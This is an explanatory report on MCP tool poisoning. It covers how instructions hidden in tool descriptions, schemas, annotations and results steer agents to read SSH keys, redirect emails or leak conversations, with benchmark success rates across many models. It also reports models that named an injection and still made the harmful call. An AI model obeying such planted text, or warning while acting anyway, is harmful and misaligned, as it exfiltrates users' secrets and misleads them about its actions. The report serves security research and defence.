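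Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together after finding gaps in their own use of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Jonathan Hefner, another maintainer, objected to an early draft of a different proposal because he couldn't see how a client would behave differently with the new annotations. The MCP project now suggests asking first what a client would do differently with any new annotation, and also whether the annotation would still help if some servers got it wrong. If an annotation has to be true to be useful, the guarantee belongs in access controls or the software that runs the tool.

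### Where tool definitions rank among instructions

A model also needs a rule for which instruction to follow when a tool description conflicts with the user. Such a rule is called an *instruction hierarchy*. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the usual order as system message first, then user, then tool. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) adds the conversation history between user and tool. But "tool" in these orders means a tool's output. Paixão and colleagues point out that a tool definition isn't a message and has no role of its own. A hierarchy based on message roles therefore gives it no clear rank.

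OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks tool descriptions indirectly. It has five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root (rules nobody can override), system, developer, user and guideline. Tool outputs have no authority, and neither does quoted or untrusted text in other messages. However, the list of available tools and their documentation arrives in a system or developer message, and ordinary text in such a message has that message's authority. Read literally, these rules rank a tool description written by a third party above the user, as the prompt format of the gpt-oss models does.

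OpenAI may not intend the literal reading. The Model Spec also tells the model to consider whether a tool is trustworthy before calling it, and to ask the user before an action with serious consequences if it is unclear where an instruction came from. These rules could lead a model to reject a suspicious description, although the description may be most of what the model knows about the tool. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions. People who write third-party tools fit none of these groups well. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't mention the authority of tools.

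*Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) placed identical malicious text in the user's message, a tool's metadata or its output, and compared how often ten production models followed it. General-purpose models were much less likely to follow the text in metadata than in the user's message. This difference was far smaller for models built for agent work. Models were also much more likely to treat the text as an instruction in a tool's description than in its output, even when the available tools were identical. The general-purpose models therefore seem to rank definitions below the user and above tool output, which doesn't match the literal reading of OpenAI's rules.

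Model makers have to give tool definitions some authority, because good definitions contain instructions. Anthropic tells developers to include when not to use a tool, and the model should follow those instructions. But a definition's authority should depend on what each instruction is about. A weather tool's developer has good reason to tell the model how to call that tool, but none to tell it what to do with the user's email. A hierarchy that gives each message a single rank can't express this limit, because both instructions may appear in the same description.

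### Who should check tool definitions?

A *framework* is a code library for building agents, and it often handles the step between an MCP server and the model. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) read the code of 11 frameworks and, for comparison, tested OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. None of them checked tool descriptions before passing them to the model. Before publishing, the researchers sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five.

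| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, first report | Authenticity of server data | The library should pass on exactly what the server supplies |
| LangChain, second report | Skipped checks of tool inputs against their schemas | The code works as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Schemas that change | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation treats servers as trusted |
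| MCP software kit | Rug pulls | Hosts should review tool calls |
| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | Servers are part of a trusted configuration, and users should vet them like any other outside service |

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that no layer of the system takes responsibility for security. The vendors' replies only partly support this. The five reports covered different weaknesses, and the researchers classed only the one to deepset as tool poisoning. None of the reports concerned the behaviour of a particular model or the rules of a tool directory. In most of the replies, the vendor also names someone who should do the checking, with one naming the host and two naming whoever installs the server. The researchers take LangChain's position to be that validation is up to model providers, but the replies they quote don't mention model providers. The vendors share the view that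 checking belongs outside their own product, though deepset agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

Only a rule in the protocol itself could apply to every host. Shaikh and Montaruli want MCP to require a field that distinguishes descriptive text from instructions, so that hosts can treat the two differently. They also want clients to record a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for each description and raise an alert if it changes. The field would have the same weakness as annotations, because a malicious server could label its instructions as description. The client computes the hash itself, so the hash doesn't depend on the server's honesty.

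MCP has been moving in the other direction on some security matters. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July revision shifts enforcement from the protocol to developers and their systems, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the same shift. One reason is that servers no longer keep sessions. In the online shop example, the model carries a basket number from one call to the next as plain text. Kale warns that an attacker who gets the model to reveal or accept such a number may be able to use it like a password. The specification advises servers with a login to check on every call that the caller has a right to that basket, but labels this advice non-binding.

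Frameworks are well placed to check tool descriptions because every description passes through their code. Checking would add little work, since none of the frameworks tested fetched the tool list more than once per session. LangChain objects that its library is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The objection has some merit, because a general library can't know which servers a customer trusts, and legitimate descriptions are full of instructions. But the library could record the definitions and notify the application when one changes, without interpreting the change.

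Several frameworks have features that resemble such a check but don't screen tool descriptions for harmful text. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, but the user doesn't see the description that led the model to make it. smolagents can run code in a sandbox, which limits the damage after the model has read the harmful text. Pydantic AI checks that schemas have the right structure, but a harmful sentence is a valid string and passes. It also refuses to register two tools with the same name, which happened to block some of the attacks before the model had read anything.

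Model makers have the strongest record so far, because all the deliberate resistance Shaikh and Montaruli observed came from the models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% to 49.7% depending on the model. Training also protects users whose host does no checking. Shaikh and Montaruli object that no provider guarantees this resistance by contract and that any update could change it. Even a perfectly resistant model would miss the weather tool that secretly stores locations, because the model never sees the code that stores them.

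A directory that lists servers can examine a definition once for everyone who installs it, and its reviewers may be able to compare the text with the code. The NSA recommends that organisations do this for themselves by enrolling servers in an internal registry and giving new ones their strictest code review. It also advises them to prefer maintained projects, since many popular servers are no longer maintained. A listing is weaker evidence for a remote server, because its operator can change both the code and the definition after the review. A directory also doesn't help with servers that employees install without telling anyone. The *MCP Top 10*, a beta list of security risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, includes these as "Shadow MCP Servers" and places tool poisoning third.

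Microsoft and deepset place the duty to check on the user or the organisation that installs the server. They have a point, because the user decided to connect the server and knows best whether a call fits the task. Organisations can also do much of what the NSA recommends, such as keeping an inventory of servers and versions, separating tools for public data from tools for sensitive data, and verifying the origin of tools that agents discover while running. But an individual using a chat program usually can't read the definitions or inspect a remote server's code, and may not hear about changes. More frequent confirmation requests would not necessarily help. OpenAI warns in the Model Spec that asking people to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically.

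## How can one tool's description change the use of other tools?

A host loads tool definitions before the user asks for anything. According to *MCP*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, Anthropic's chat program Claude Desktop requests them from each server every time it starts and inserts them into the system prompt. Unless the host defers loading a definition, its text is therefore in the model's context during every task, even if the model never calls the tool.

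Tool poisoning works because the model reads tool descriptions before it calls any tool. *Jumping the line* (2025), from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, argues that this gets around two of MCP's protections. First, users are supposed to consent before a tool runs, so that a tool can do harm only when the model calls it, but a poisoned description can affect the model without a call. Second, MCP keeps servers separate, so a malicious server has no connection to the user's email server. But the model can use both, and it carries out the malicious server's instruction as an ordinary email call.

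The formula for the model's choice can be extended to show this. If a stands for the arguments the model writes, then:

**(t, a) = M(q, d₁, …, dₙ)**

A poisoned definition can change the tool t, the arguments a or both.

### Two demonstrations in the Cursor editor

The term "tool poisoning" comes from the *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025 by Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs, which develops security tools for agents. They tested two malicious tools in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Each tool was a calculator for adding two numbers, with harmful instructions in its description.

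In the first test, the calculator took two numbers and a third argument of free text. When the user asked for a sum, the agent first read Cursor's MCP settings file and a private SSH key, which lets its owner log in to other machines, from the user's computer. It then put the contents of both files into the third argument, so the call sent them to the malicious server. The settings file often contains credentials for the user's other MCP servers, so a single request for a sum could expose accounts unrelated to the calculator.

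Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its confirmation window showed little more than the tool's name, so the user approved what looked like a request to add numbers. Even the expanded view left out part of the input, including the key.

The second test used two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with the calculator. The user asked the agent to email a particular person. The agent called the trusted email tool but entered the attacker's address as the recipient. The change appeared only in the call's arguments. The attack didn't require the agent to use the calculator, so someone who later read the log might find only a trusted tool used for its usual purpose.

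A window that shows every argument would give the user a chance to notice a wrong address, but its layout can still hide part of an argument. In Invariant Labs' later WhatsApp demonstration, which the NSA's guidance also describes, the text in Cursor's window included the stolen messages. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, explains that they were beyond the window's right edge and that Cursor hid horizontal scrollbars by default. The attacker's phone number was visible, but the message looked like a short greeting.

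Even a complete display is little help if the user can't judge what it shows. Trail of Bits tested a description that led the model to add a command to the shell commands it wrote. The added command let every account on the computer read and change the files in the user's home directory. People often ask an assistant about work at the edge of their expertise, so many would not recognise such a command as harmful. Others have set their editor to run commands without asking.

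Invariant Labs' tests show that these attacks were possible, but the company doesn't report how many times it ran the tests. It also sells the kind of protection it recommends. Trail of Bits got a similar result with several applications, including Claude Desktop, so the weakness was not limited to Cursor. Models have changed since then and now differ widely in how often they follow such instructions.

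### Which tool, when, and with what arguments

The published attacks differ in what they change about the model's behaviour.

| What changes | Example | Does the model call the poisoned tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool the model calls | The user asks for a new file, and the model uses a trusted file tool to read a private key | No |
| When it calls a tool | An everyday phrase leads the model to send the whole conversation to the poisoned tool | Yes |
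| Which arguments it sends | An email goes to the attacker's address | No |

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on 45 real MCP servers, distinguishes two ways a poisoned tool description can change which tool the model calls. In the first, the user asks for something the poisoned tool appears to offer, such as the current time, and the model calls a trusted file tool to read a private file. In the second, the user's request has no obvious link to the poisoned tool, which looks like a background process such as a security check, and the user may not know the tool exists.

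An attack can make a tool call depend on something in the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a poisoned tool that the model calls when the user types a common phrase. The call sends the server everything the user and the model have written so far. Until someone uses the phrase, the server may appear to do nothing, so a short trial of the tool could easily miss the problem.

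Attacks on arguments don't change which tool the model chooses. If the user wants to send an email, the model still calls the email tool, so a host that checks only the choice of tool will find nothing wrong. Nearly half of the cases that Wang and colleagues list are attacks on arguments. An attack can also add an argument, such as the unauthorised blind-copy recipient described in *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to MCP systems. The email still reaches the right person, so neither the sender nor the intended recipient has much reason to suspect anything.

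In all the attacks Wang and colleagues designed, a legitimate tool performs the harmful action. One reason they give is that permission systems are more likely to restrict a new, unknown tool than an established one. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the variant in which the model never calls the poisoned tool "implicit tool poisoning". The highest attack success rate it reports is 84.2%, on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model.

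A poisoned description might also affect the model's answers without any tool call. Trail of Bits suggests that such a description could make a model write subtly insecure code or omit security alerts from its reports to an engineer, but it gives no test results for these scenarios.

Writers use "shadowing" in different ways. *MCP-38* follows Invariant Labs in using it for instructions that change how the model uses another server's tools. In *MCP-DPT* (2026), it means a malicious tool whose name and description closely imitate those of a trusted one. The difference matters for defence because a host that rejects duplicate names would stop some imitations but not a calculator tool whose description tells the model to redirect email.

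### When honest tools affect one another

Harmless tool descriptions can mention other tools. Shaikh and Montaruli collected 125 harmless descriptions from ten MCP servers, and at least six of the descriptions named another tool on the same server, for example to direct the model to a better way of reading text files. Such references help the model choose a tool, and they work in the same way as shadowing.

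Tools can also interfere with each other without any such wording. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* considers what happens when GitHub's MCP server is added to Magentic-One, the company's team of cooperating agents. The agents could then reach GitHub through a web browser, the command line or the new server. If one agent switches to a different branch of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch, and another agent may continue with the wrong version.

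Anthropic rejects tool descriptions for its directory of MCP connectors if they interfere with Claude's calls to other tools, contain hidden instructions or tell Claude to behave in ways unrelated to the tool's function. Anthropic's *Software Directory Policy* makes an exception for interference that the user has requested and intended.

That exception is reasonable, but it means that reading a description isn't always enough to tell whether it is harmful. Suppose a description tells the model to copy every outgoing email to an archive address. A company that has to keep records might install the tool for this purpose, but the same instruction would be an attack on a user who only wanted a calculator.

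### Harmful text in other fields

A harmful instruction can also be placed outside the tool description, since the model reads other parts of the definition too. In *Poison everywhere* (May 2025), Kosman, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, moved the instruction from the description to four places in a calculator's input schema and tried each version in Cursor.

| Place in the schema | Result in Cursor |
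|---|---|
| Data type of an argument | Cursor rejected the tool because its schema was invalid |
| List of required arguments | The model tried to follow the instruction, but Cursor rejected the call |
| An extra field that is not part of the tool's normal schema | The model followed the instruction |
| Name of an argument | The model did what the name implied |

Cursor's checks stopped the first two attempts. In the second, the model had already acted on the text, so a host with looser checks might have let the call through. These were single demonstrations in one editor, so they don't show how often each version would work.

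The test with the argument's name is the most difficult for people who review definitions, because there was no suspicious command for them to find. The description was accurate and the schema was valid, but the argument's odd name suggested that it should contain a private key, and the model supplied one.

Shaikh and Montaruli also tested harmful text in tool annotations, and some of those attacks succeeded. A malicious server can put instructions for the model in annotations if the host passes their text to the model. It can do the same with the general instructions that an MCP server can supply about itself, so the security tool in Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) scans these as well as the tool descriptions.

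### Instructions in definitions and in results

In another kind of indirect prompt injection, the harmful instruction is in a tool's result, which the model reads only after calling the tool. A definition usually comes from whoever wrote or runs the server, but a result can contain text from anyone whose messages, web pages or documents the tool retrieves.

Willison points out that the WhatsApp server could deliver harmful instructions to the model even without a malicious server beside it. A stranger could send the user a message containing the instructions, and the model would read them the next time it listed the user's messages.

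Some researchers use "tool poisoning" both for attacks that put harmful text in a tool's definition and for attacks that put it in a tool's result. Kosman describes a weather tool with an accurate description and ordinary code, which requests the forecast from an outside weather service. The service replies with a false error message with a request for the user's SSH key. To fix the error, the model reads the key with another server's file tool and includes it in a second request. The service then returns the forecast. Kosman calls this an "advanced tool poisoning attack", but the harmful text is in a result, so even a perfect check of the tool's definition would not find it.

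When Wang and colleagues moved harmful instructions from tests of tool results into tool descriptions, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero. They suggest that such instructions make sense in the middle of a task but give the model no occasion to act when they appear in a description. This seems to conflict with Syed and Yasaei's finding that models follow text more readily in a description than in a result, but the two studies used different texts and models. Either way, a model's resistance to harmful instructions in tool results is weak evidence that it will resist them in tool descriptions.

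### Is a user with a malicious server already compromised?

One objection is that tool poisoning gives attackers nothing they don't already have. A commenter called anaisbetts made this argument in an April 2025 Hacker News discussion titled *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*. An MCP server runs with the user's permissions, so it can read an SSH key directly instead of tricking a model into reading it. On this view, the attacks are a roundabout form of a risk that comes with any software package or editor extension. Microsoft used a similar argument when it rejected the report on AutoGen.

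The objection is strong when the server runs on the user's machine with full access. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that a malicious server started by the host as a local program "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that the official software kits do not defend against it. If the calculator in Invariant Labs' first test runs locally with such access, its author can read the SSH key and the settings file directly. The credentials in that file may then give access to the user's other services without shadowing.

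Poisoning a tool's description can help an attacker avoid detection. The server's code may only add numbers, so a reviewer who reads only the code will approve it. The theft would appear in the log as calls the user's own agent made.

The objection fails for a remote server, which runs on its operator's machine. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, say that the main concern with remote servers is access to data, because these servers don't directly control the user's computer. Suppose a user connects a remote weather server to an agent that also has a file tool. With an honest tool description, the weather company receives the locations that the user asks about. It could store them or return false forecasts, but it couldn't open the user's files. A poisoned description could lead the agent to read a file and send its contents as part of a weather request,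 so the company would be using access that the user gave only to the agent.

Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion, jstanley, gave much the same answer. A user may knowingly let an agent read an SSH key without realising that the provider of a weather tool could then get it too. Security researchers call this a *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with legitimate authority misuses it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

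A poisoned description gives the weather server's operator very little if no other server is connected and the conversation contains nothing private, because the operator gains from the agent's use of its other tools.

A *sandbox* restricts what a program can reach, so a local server inside one, like a remote server, can't read the SSH key itself. But the agent outside the sandbox still reads the server's tool definitions and may have a tool that can read the key. The sandbox doesn't stop the server's description from leading the model to use that tool.

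Attackers can also easily meet Microsoft's condition that they control the server. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that they can publish their own server and wait for someone to install it or copy it from a shared configuration file. A user who adds a weather server this way has agreed to use a weather service, but not to let its operator direct the email tool.

Beurer-Kellner accepted part of the objection in the Hacker News discussion. He thought package managers should vet servers that run locally, but said remote ones are harder to verify. A remote server can offer different tools to different users, so a reviewer who connects to it may receive harmless definitions while the intended victim's model receives others.

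## How often do models follow poisoned tool definitions?

Published attack success rates for poisoned tool definitions range from below 1% to nearly 100%. Differences between models explain part of this range, and the rest comes from how researchers build their tests and what they count as a success.

### The first large benchmark

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark of 1,348 test cases built from 353 tools on 45 real MCP servers. Each case has an ordinary user request and a poisoned tool. Language models drafted the cases, and the researchers checked by hand that one of the server's legitimate tools could carry out the harmful action. In each test, they put the poisoned definition in the system prompt with the server's real ones, sent the user's request and recorded the tool calls the model wrote.

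The researchers tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 20 settings. The average attack success rate was 36.5%, and OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest, at 72.8%. Attacks that changed the arguments of a tool call succeeded most often, at 46.7%. The researchers suggest that models find these harder to notice because the call is the one the user wanted.

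The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the planted text. In 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues didn't count these calls as successful attacks because they had designed the attacks to work through legitimate tools, but such calls could also do harm in practice.

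### How much the test matters

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran real tools and then checked the agent's workspace for effects such as a changed file. They tested ten models with 2,000 attack cases of 12 types, and the attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average. This average covers much more than poisoned descriptions. Instructions in tool descriptions succeeded only 20.21% of the time, while tools that asked for information they didn't need got it 76.5% of the time.

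GPT-4o-mini followed instructions in tool descriptions in 2.62% of Zhang and colleagues' tests, compared with 61.8% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The model is nominally the same, so most of the gap must come from differences between the tests. Zhang and colleagues' instructions were unrelated to the user's request, whereas Wang and colleagues wrote theirs to fit it.

Other tests have found rates near 100%. *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran 32 cases five times each on eight models. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 98% to 100% of the time for command execution, code injection and leaks of sensitive information. Attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3 32B succeeded 15% of the time for command execution but 96% for code injection, so a model's rate depends on the kind of harm even within one benchmark. The models usually completed the user's own request as well, so the user would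 have had little reason to look further.

### Eighteen models in working frameworks

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Shaikh and Montaruli tested newer models on 22–24 July 2026. They used 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 configurations (11 frameworks, plus OpenAI's interface without a framework), for a total of 9,720 combinations.

Each agent had access to a legitimate server, with tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious one. The researchers planted a secret in the agent's workspace and set up a web server that simulated the attacker's and logged everything it received. Each run began with a harmless user request. The harmful text was in a tool description in 26 scenarios, and in places such as input schemas, annotations and tool results in the others.

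Excluding errors and skipped runs, the attack succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 runs (22.9%), but the rate depended heavily on the model.

| Maker | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0.4%; Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B: 4.1% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 3.6%; V3.2: 44.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1% |
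| Mistral | Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Large 3: 43.7% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5: 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7% |

The attack success rate for Claude Fable 5 is based on two successful attacks in 465 runs. In some other runs, a content filter stopped the request before the model wrote anything, and the researchers excluded these as errors. Counting them as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, but an attacker gains nothing from a blocked request.

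Some newer models recognised the attacks, which hardly ever happened in 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 runs and cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the attack in 453 runs but refused in only 17 of them, so in most it completed the task without mentioning the attack.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, and its rate of 1.9% is among the lowest in the table. But in four of the ten runs in which the attack succeeded, the model described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A test that graded only the model's words could have recorded these four runs as successful defences. A user who read the warning might assume the model had stopped.

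The choice of framework made little difference on average. Nine of the 12 configurations had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. A statistical test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.91), though the test is only a rough guide because all configurations ran the same models and scenarios.

The three exceptions have technical causes. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completes the outgoing call requested in a poisoned description, although the model still writes the call. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because its ban on duplicate tool names stopped 250 runs. Without those runs, its rate would be 25.0%, about the same as the others. The rate for smolagents was higher, at 34.4%. This framework presents tools to the model as documented Python objects, and Shaikh and Montaruli think this format bypasses safety training based on structured definitions.

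The framework can still greatly affect a particular model. Across the nine similar configurations, Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points, while the rates of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 didn't vary at all. To know how an agent behaves, a developer therefore has to test its model in the framework it uses.

A second full run produced similar results. The overall rate differed by 0.1 points, and 93.5% of the combinations had the same outcome. Shaikh and Montaruli also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

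### How many attacks stole data?

A "success" in this study can mean anything from a suspicious tool call to a confirmed theft. The researchers report how strong the evidence was in each case.

| What happened | Runs | Share of successes | Share of valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planted secret reached the attacker's web server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached that server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
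| The agent made a harmful call, but nothing reached that server | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

Verified theft therefore occurred in about one valid run in 36. This probably understates the danger, because many of the calls in the last row could not have reached the web server. In 1,067 of these runs, the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools, which the researchers had built only to record the call and return a dummy reply. A real attacker would have received whatever the agent put in the call. In another 290 runs, the agent read the planted file, which involves no network traffic. These 290 runs show that the agent followed the attacker's instruction, but not that a secret would have left the machine.

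Different definitions of success are also one reason the averages of 36.5% in 2025 and 22.9% in 2026 don't measure progress. Wang and colleagues treated a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failed attack, while Shaikh and Montaruli counted the 1,067 calls to the malicious server's tools as successes. Without those calls, the 2026 rate would be about 11%. But Shaikh and Montaruli also required the agent to send the call, while Wang and colleagues checked only what the model wrote.

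The tests also differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues wrote cases for each server's tools, while Shaikh and Montaruli ran the same 45 scenarios everywhere and included attacks through tool results. The averages also depend on which models the researchers chose, and they count a rarely used model as much as a popular one. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest comparing the highest rates instead, 72.8% and 49.7%, but these come from different models and have the same problems.

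DeepSeek-R1, the only model clearly present in both studies, had a rate of 70.9% in the first and 3.6% in the second. Because the model's name is the same, better training is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. R1 may have been less able to use tools in the later setup. We can't tell from Shaikh and Montaruli's data, because they didn't measure how often each model completed its task without an attack.

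### Are more capable models easier to mislead?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more susceptible because the attack exploits their ability to follow instructions. To carry out a poisoned instruction, a model has to identify it, connect it to the user's request, find the right tool and write valid arguments. A weak model may avoid the attack only because it fails at one of these steps.

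The paper's best evidence comes from Qwen3, because reasoning can be turned on and off in the same model. Turning it on raised the attack success rate at all four model sizes, by 22 to 35 percentage points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 23.7% to 58.5%.

The evidence for an effect of model size is weaker. Without reasoning, Qwen3's rates did not rise steadily with size. They were 14.0% at 8 billion parameters, 5.1% at 14 billion, 23.7% at 32 billion and 17.2% at 235 billion. Two of the four most susceptible models in the benchmark, o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, were smaller versions of their maker's main models.

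Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most user tasks in their tests and also had the highest attack success rate, 60.94%. They therefore combine both abilities in a single score:

**net resilient performance = share of user tasks completed under attack × (1 − attack success rate)**

Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest attack success rate of the ten models, 19.74%, but it completed only 34.1% of the users' tasks, so its combined score was 27.4%. GPT-5 had a higher attack success rate, 37.17%, but it completed 84.33% of the tasks and had the highest combined score, 53.0%. It was also an exception to the idea that capable models are the most vulnerable.

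The claim becomes clearer if the attack success rate has two factors:

**attack success rate = share of runs in which the model tries to comply × share of those attempts that work**

Suppose a weak model tries to follow the instructions in a poisoned tool definition in 60% of runs and succeeds in a quarter of those attempts, so the attack success rate is 15%. A stronger model that tries equally often and succeeds in 95% of its attempts has a rate of 57%. If its developer then trains it to distrust such instructions, so that it tries in only 2% of runs, the rate falls to 1.9%, although the model is as capable as before.

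The 2026 results fit this account better than a general rule about capability. Anthropic's newer models all had rates below 2%, compared with 12.5% for the older Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for the older Sonnet 4.5. At Mistral the rate rose instead, with Mistral Large 3 at twice the rate of its predecessor, Large 2, and above the much smaller Ministral 3. Capability doesn't determine whether a model follows a poisoned definition, though a more capable model that does follow one is better at carrying out the attack.

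Shaikh and Montaruli think each company's investment in safety training mainly explains the differences, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Their scenarios build on published techniques, so a model may also do well because it saw similar attacks in training.

### Training models to distrust what they read

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red through self-play and rewarded it for finding attacks. OpenAI uses these attacks to train its main models to resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks.

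Results on OpenAI's own tests have improved quickly. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. They succeeded in 0.21% against its successor, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company has dropped two older injection tests because recent models almost always pass them. However, GPT-Red supplies attacks for both training and the tests behind these figures, so the improvement may partly reflect familiarity with its methods.

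The security company Gray Swan ran a test with 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks' estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's models have also improved on Gray Swan's tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later Anthropic system card, says resistance to indirect injection improved again in Fable 5.1. These percentages don't show that Anthropic's models are safer than OpenAI's, because the two companies may have used different attacks and safeguards.

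All these figures are for prompt injection in general, much of it in content that an agent reads while it works, so they may not apply to tool definitions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 followed only 0.33% of instructions in tool results that were made to look as if they came from the user, but 48.85% of those in tool descriptions. GPT-5 is an old model, and newer models may be trained to resist both. However, none of the studies of tool definitions described here includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or any later model.

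Newer models also resist some kinds of attack better than others. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks on WebMCP, which lets agents use tools that web pages register. The paper compared two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks that relied on misleading descriptions had an average success rate 13 to 18 percentage points lower against the newer models under three conditions, but no lower under two others. Attacks that exploited tool registration still succeeded against the newer models 94% to 100% of the time.

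Developers can also train a separate model to monitor the agent. Zhang and colleagues tested MCIP, a classifier trained on conversations that contain risky tool use. It reduced the average attack success rate from 40.35% to 28.69%. The share of user tasks completed also fell, from 56.50% to 48.91%, because the classifier sometimes blocked calls that the task needed. For GPT-5, the loss in completed tasks outweighed the added protection, and the combined score fell from 53.0% to 46.7%.

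### Attackers who adapt

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Shaikh and Montaruli adjusted their attack texts to each model's defences. An attacker can test a text on a model and revise it before publishing the tool. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave adaptive attacks to future work.

An average over fixed texts can also hide one that works much more often than the rest. Claude Fable 5's rate of 0.4% could mean that every text works about once in 250 conversations, or that nearly all of the texts never work and one works fairly often. In the second case, an attacker who can test the texts would choose the one that works, so the average would be a poor measure of the risk to users.

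Repeated attempts matter as well. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

VentureBeat reports the results of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as it operated a computer through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 86% after ten attempts, but the actual rate was only 78.6% after 200. Some attacks therefore probably kept failing however often the testers repeated them. Safeguards reduced the success rate over 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

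Each conversation that includes a poisoned definition gives the attack another chance to work, with no further effort from the attacker. If a tool has thousands of users, some thefts could therefore succeed even if the model almost never follows the definition.

In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker who adapts tool descriptions succeeded in more than half of their tests against GPT-5.6 Luna and against models trained with SecAlign, a method that teaches models to ignore injected instructions. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, attacks on Luna succeeded 2.94% of the time, according to TechRepublic. The two sets of tests cover different kinds of injection, and the gap between their results shows that a low success rate for one kind guarantees little about the other.

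The same study reports success rates of 0% for several fixed attacks because Dai and colleagues counted an attack in these results only if it also got past five detectors, and the detectors caught the fixed texts. These rates therefore don't show that models now resist the attacks. On one of the benchmarks, two of the attacks succeeded in at least 75% of tests when there was no detector or other defence.

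## Can wording alone make a model prefer one tool over another?

Suppose an agent has five weather tools that give equally good forecasts, and each provider earns a small fee per call. Each provider then has a reason to write a description that draws calls away from the others. *Selection manipulation* means wording a tool definition so that the model picks that tool over equivalent ones. Unlike tool poisoning, it only promotes the provider's own tool. The description need not mention the user's files or other providers' tools, and it may contain nothing provably false, since nobody can disprove that a forecast is "world-class".

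A flattering description can still influence a model that resists every hidden instruction, because the description looks like ordinary documentation. The method takes calls from competing tools, so it doesn't work if the user has connected only one weather server.

### Two identical tools with different descriptions

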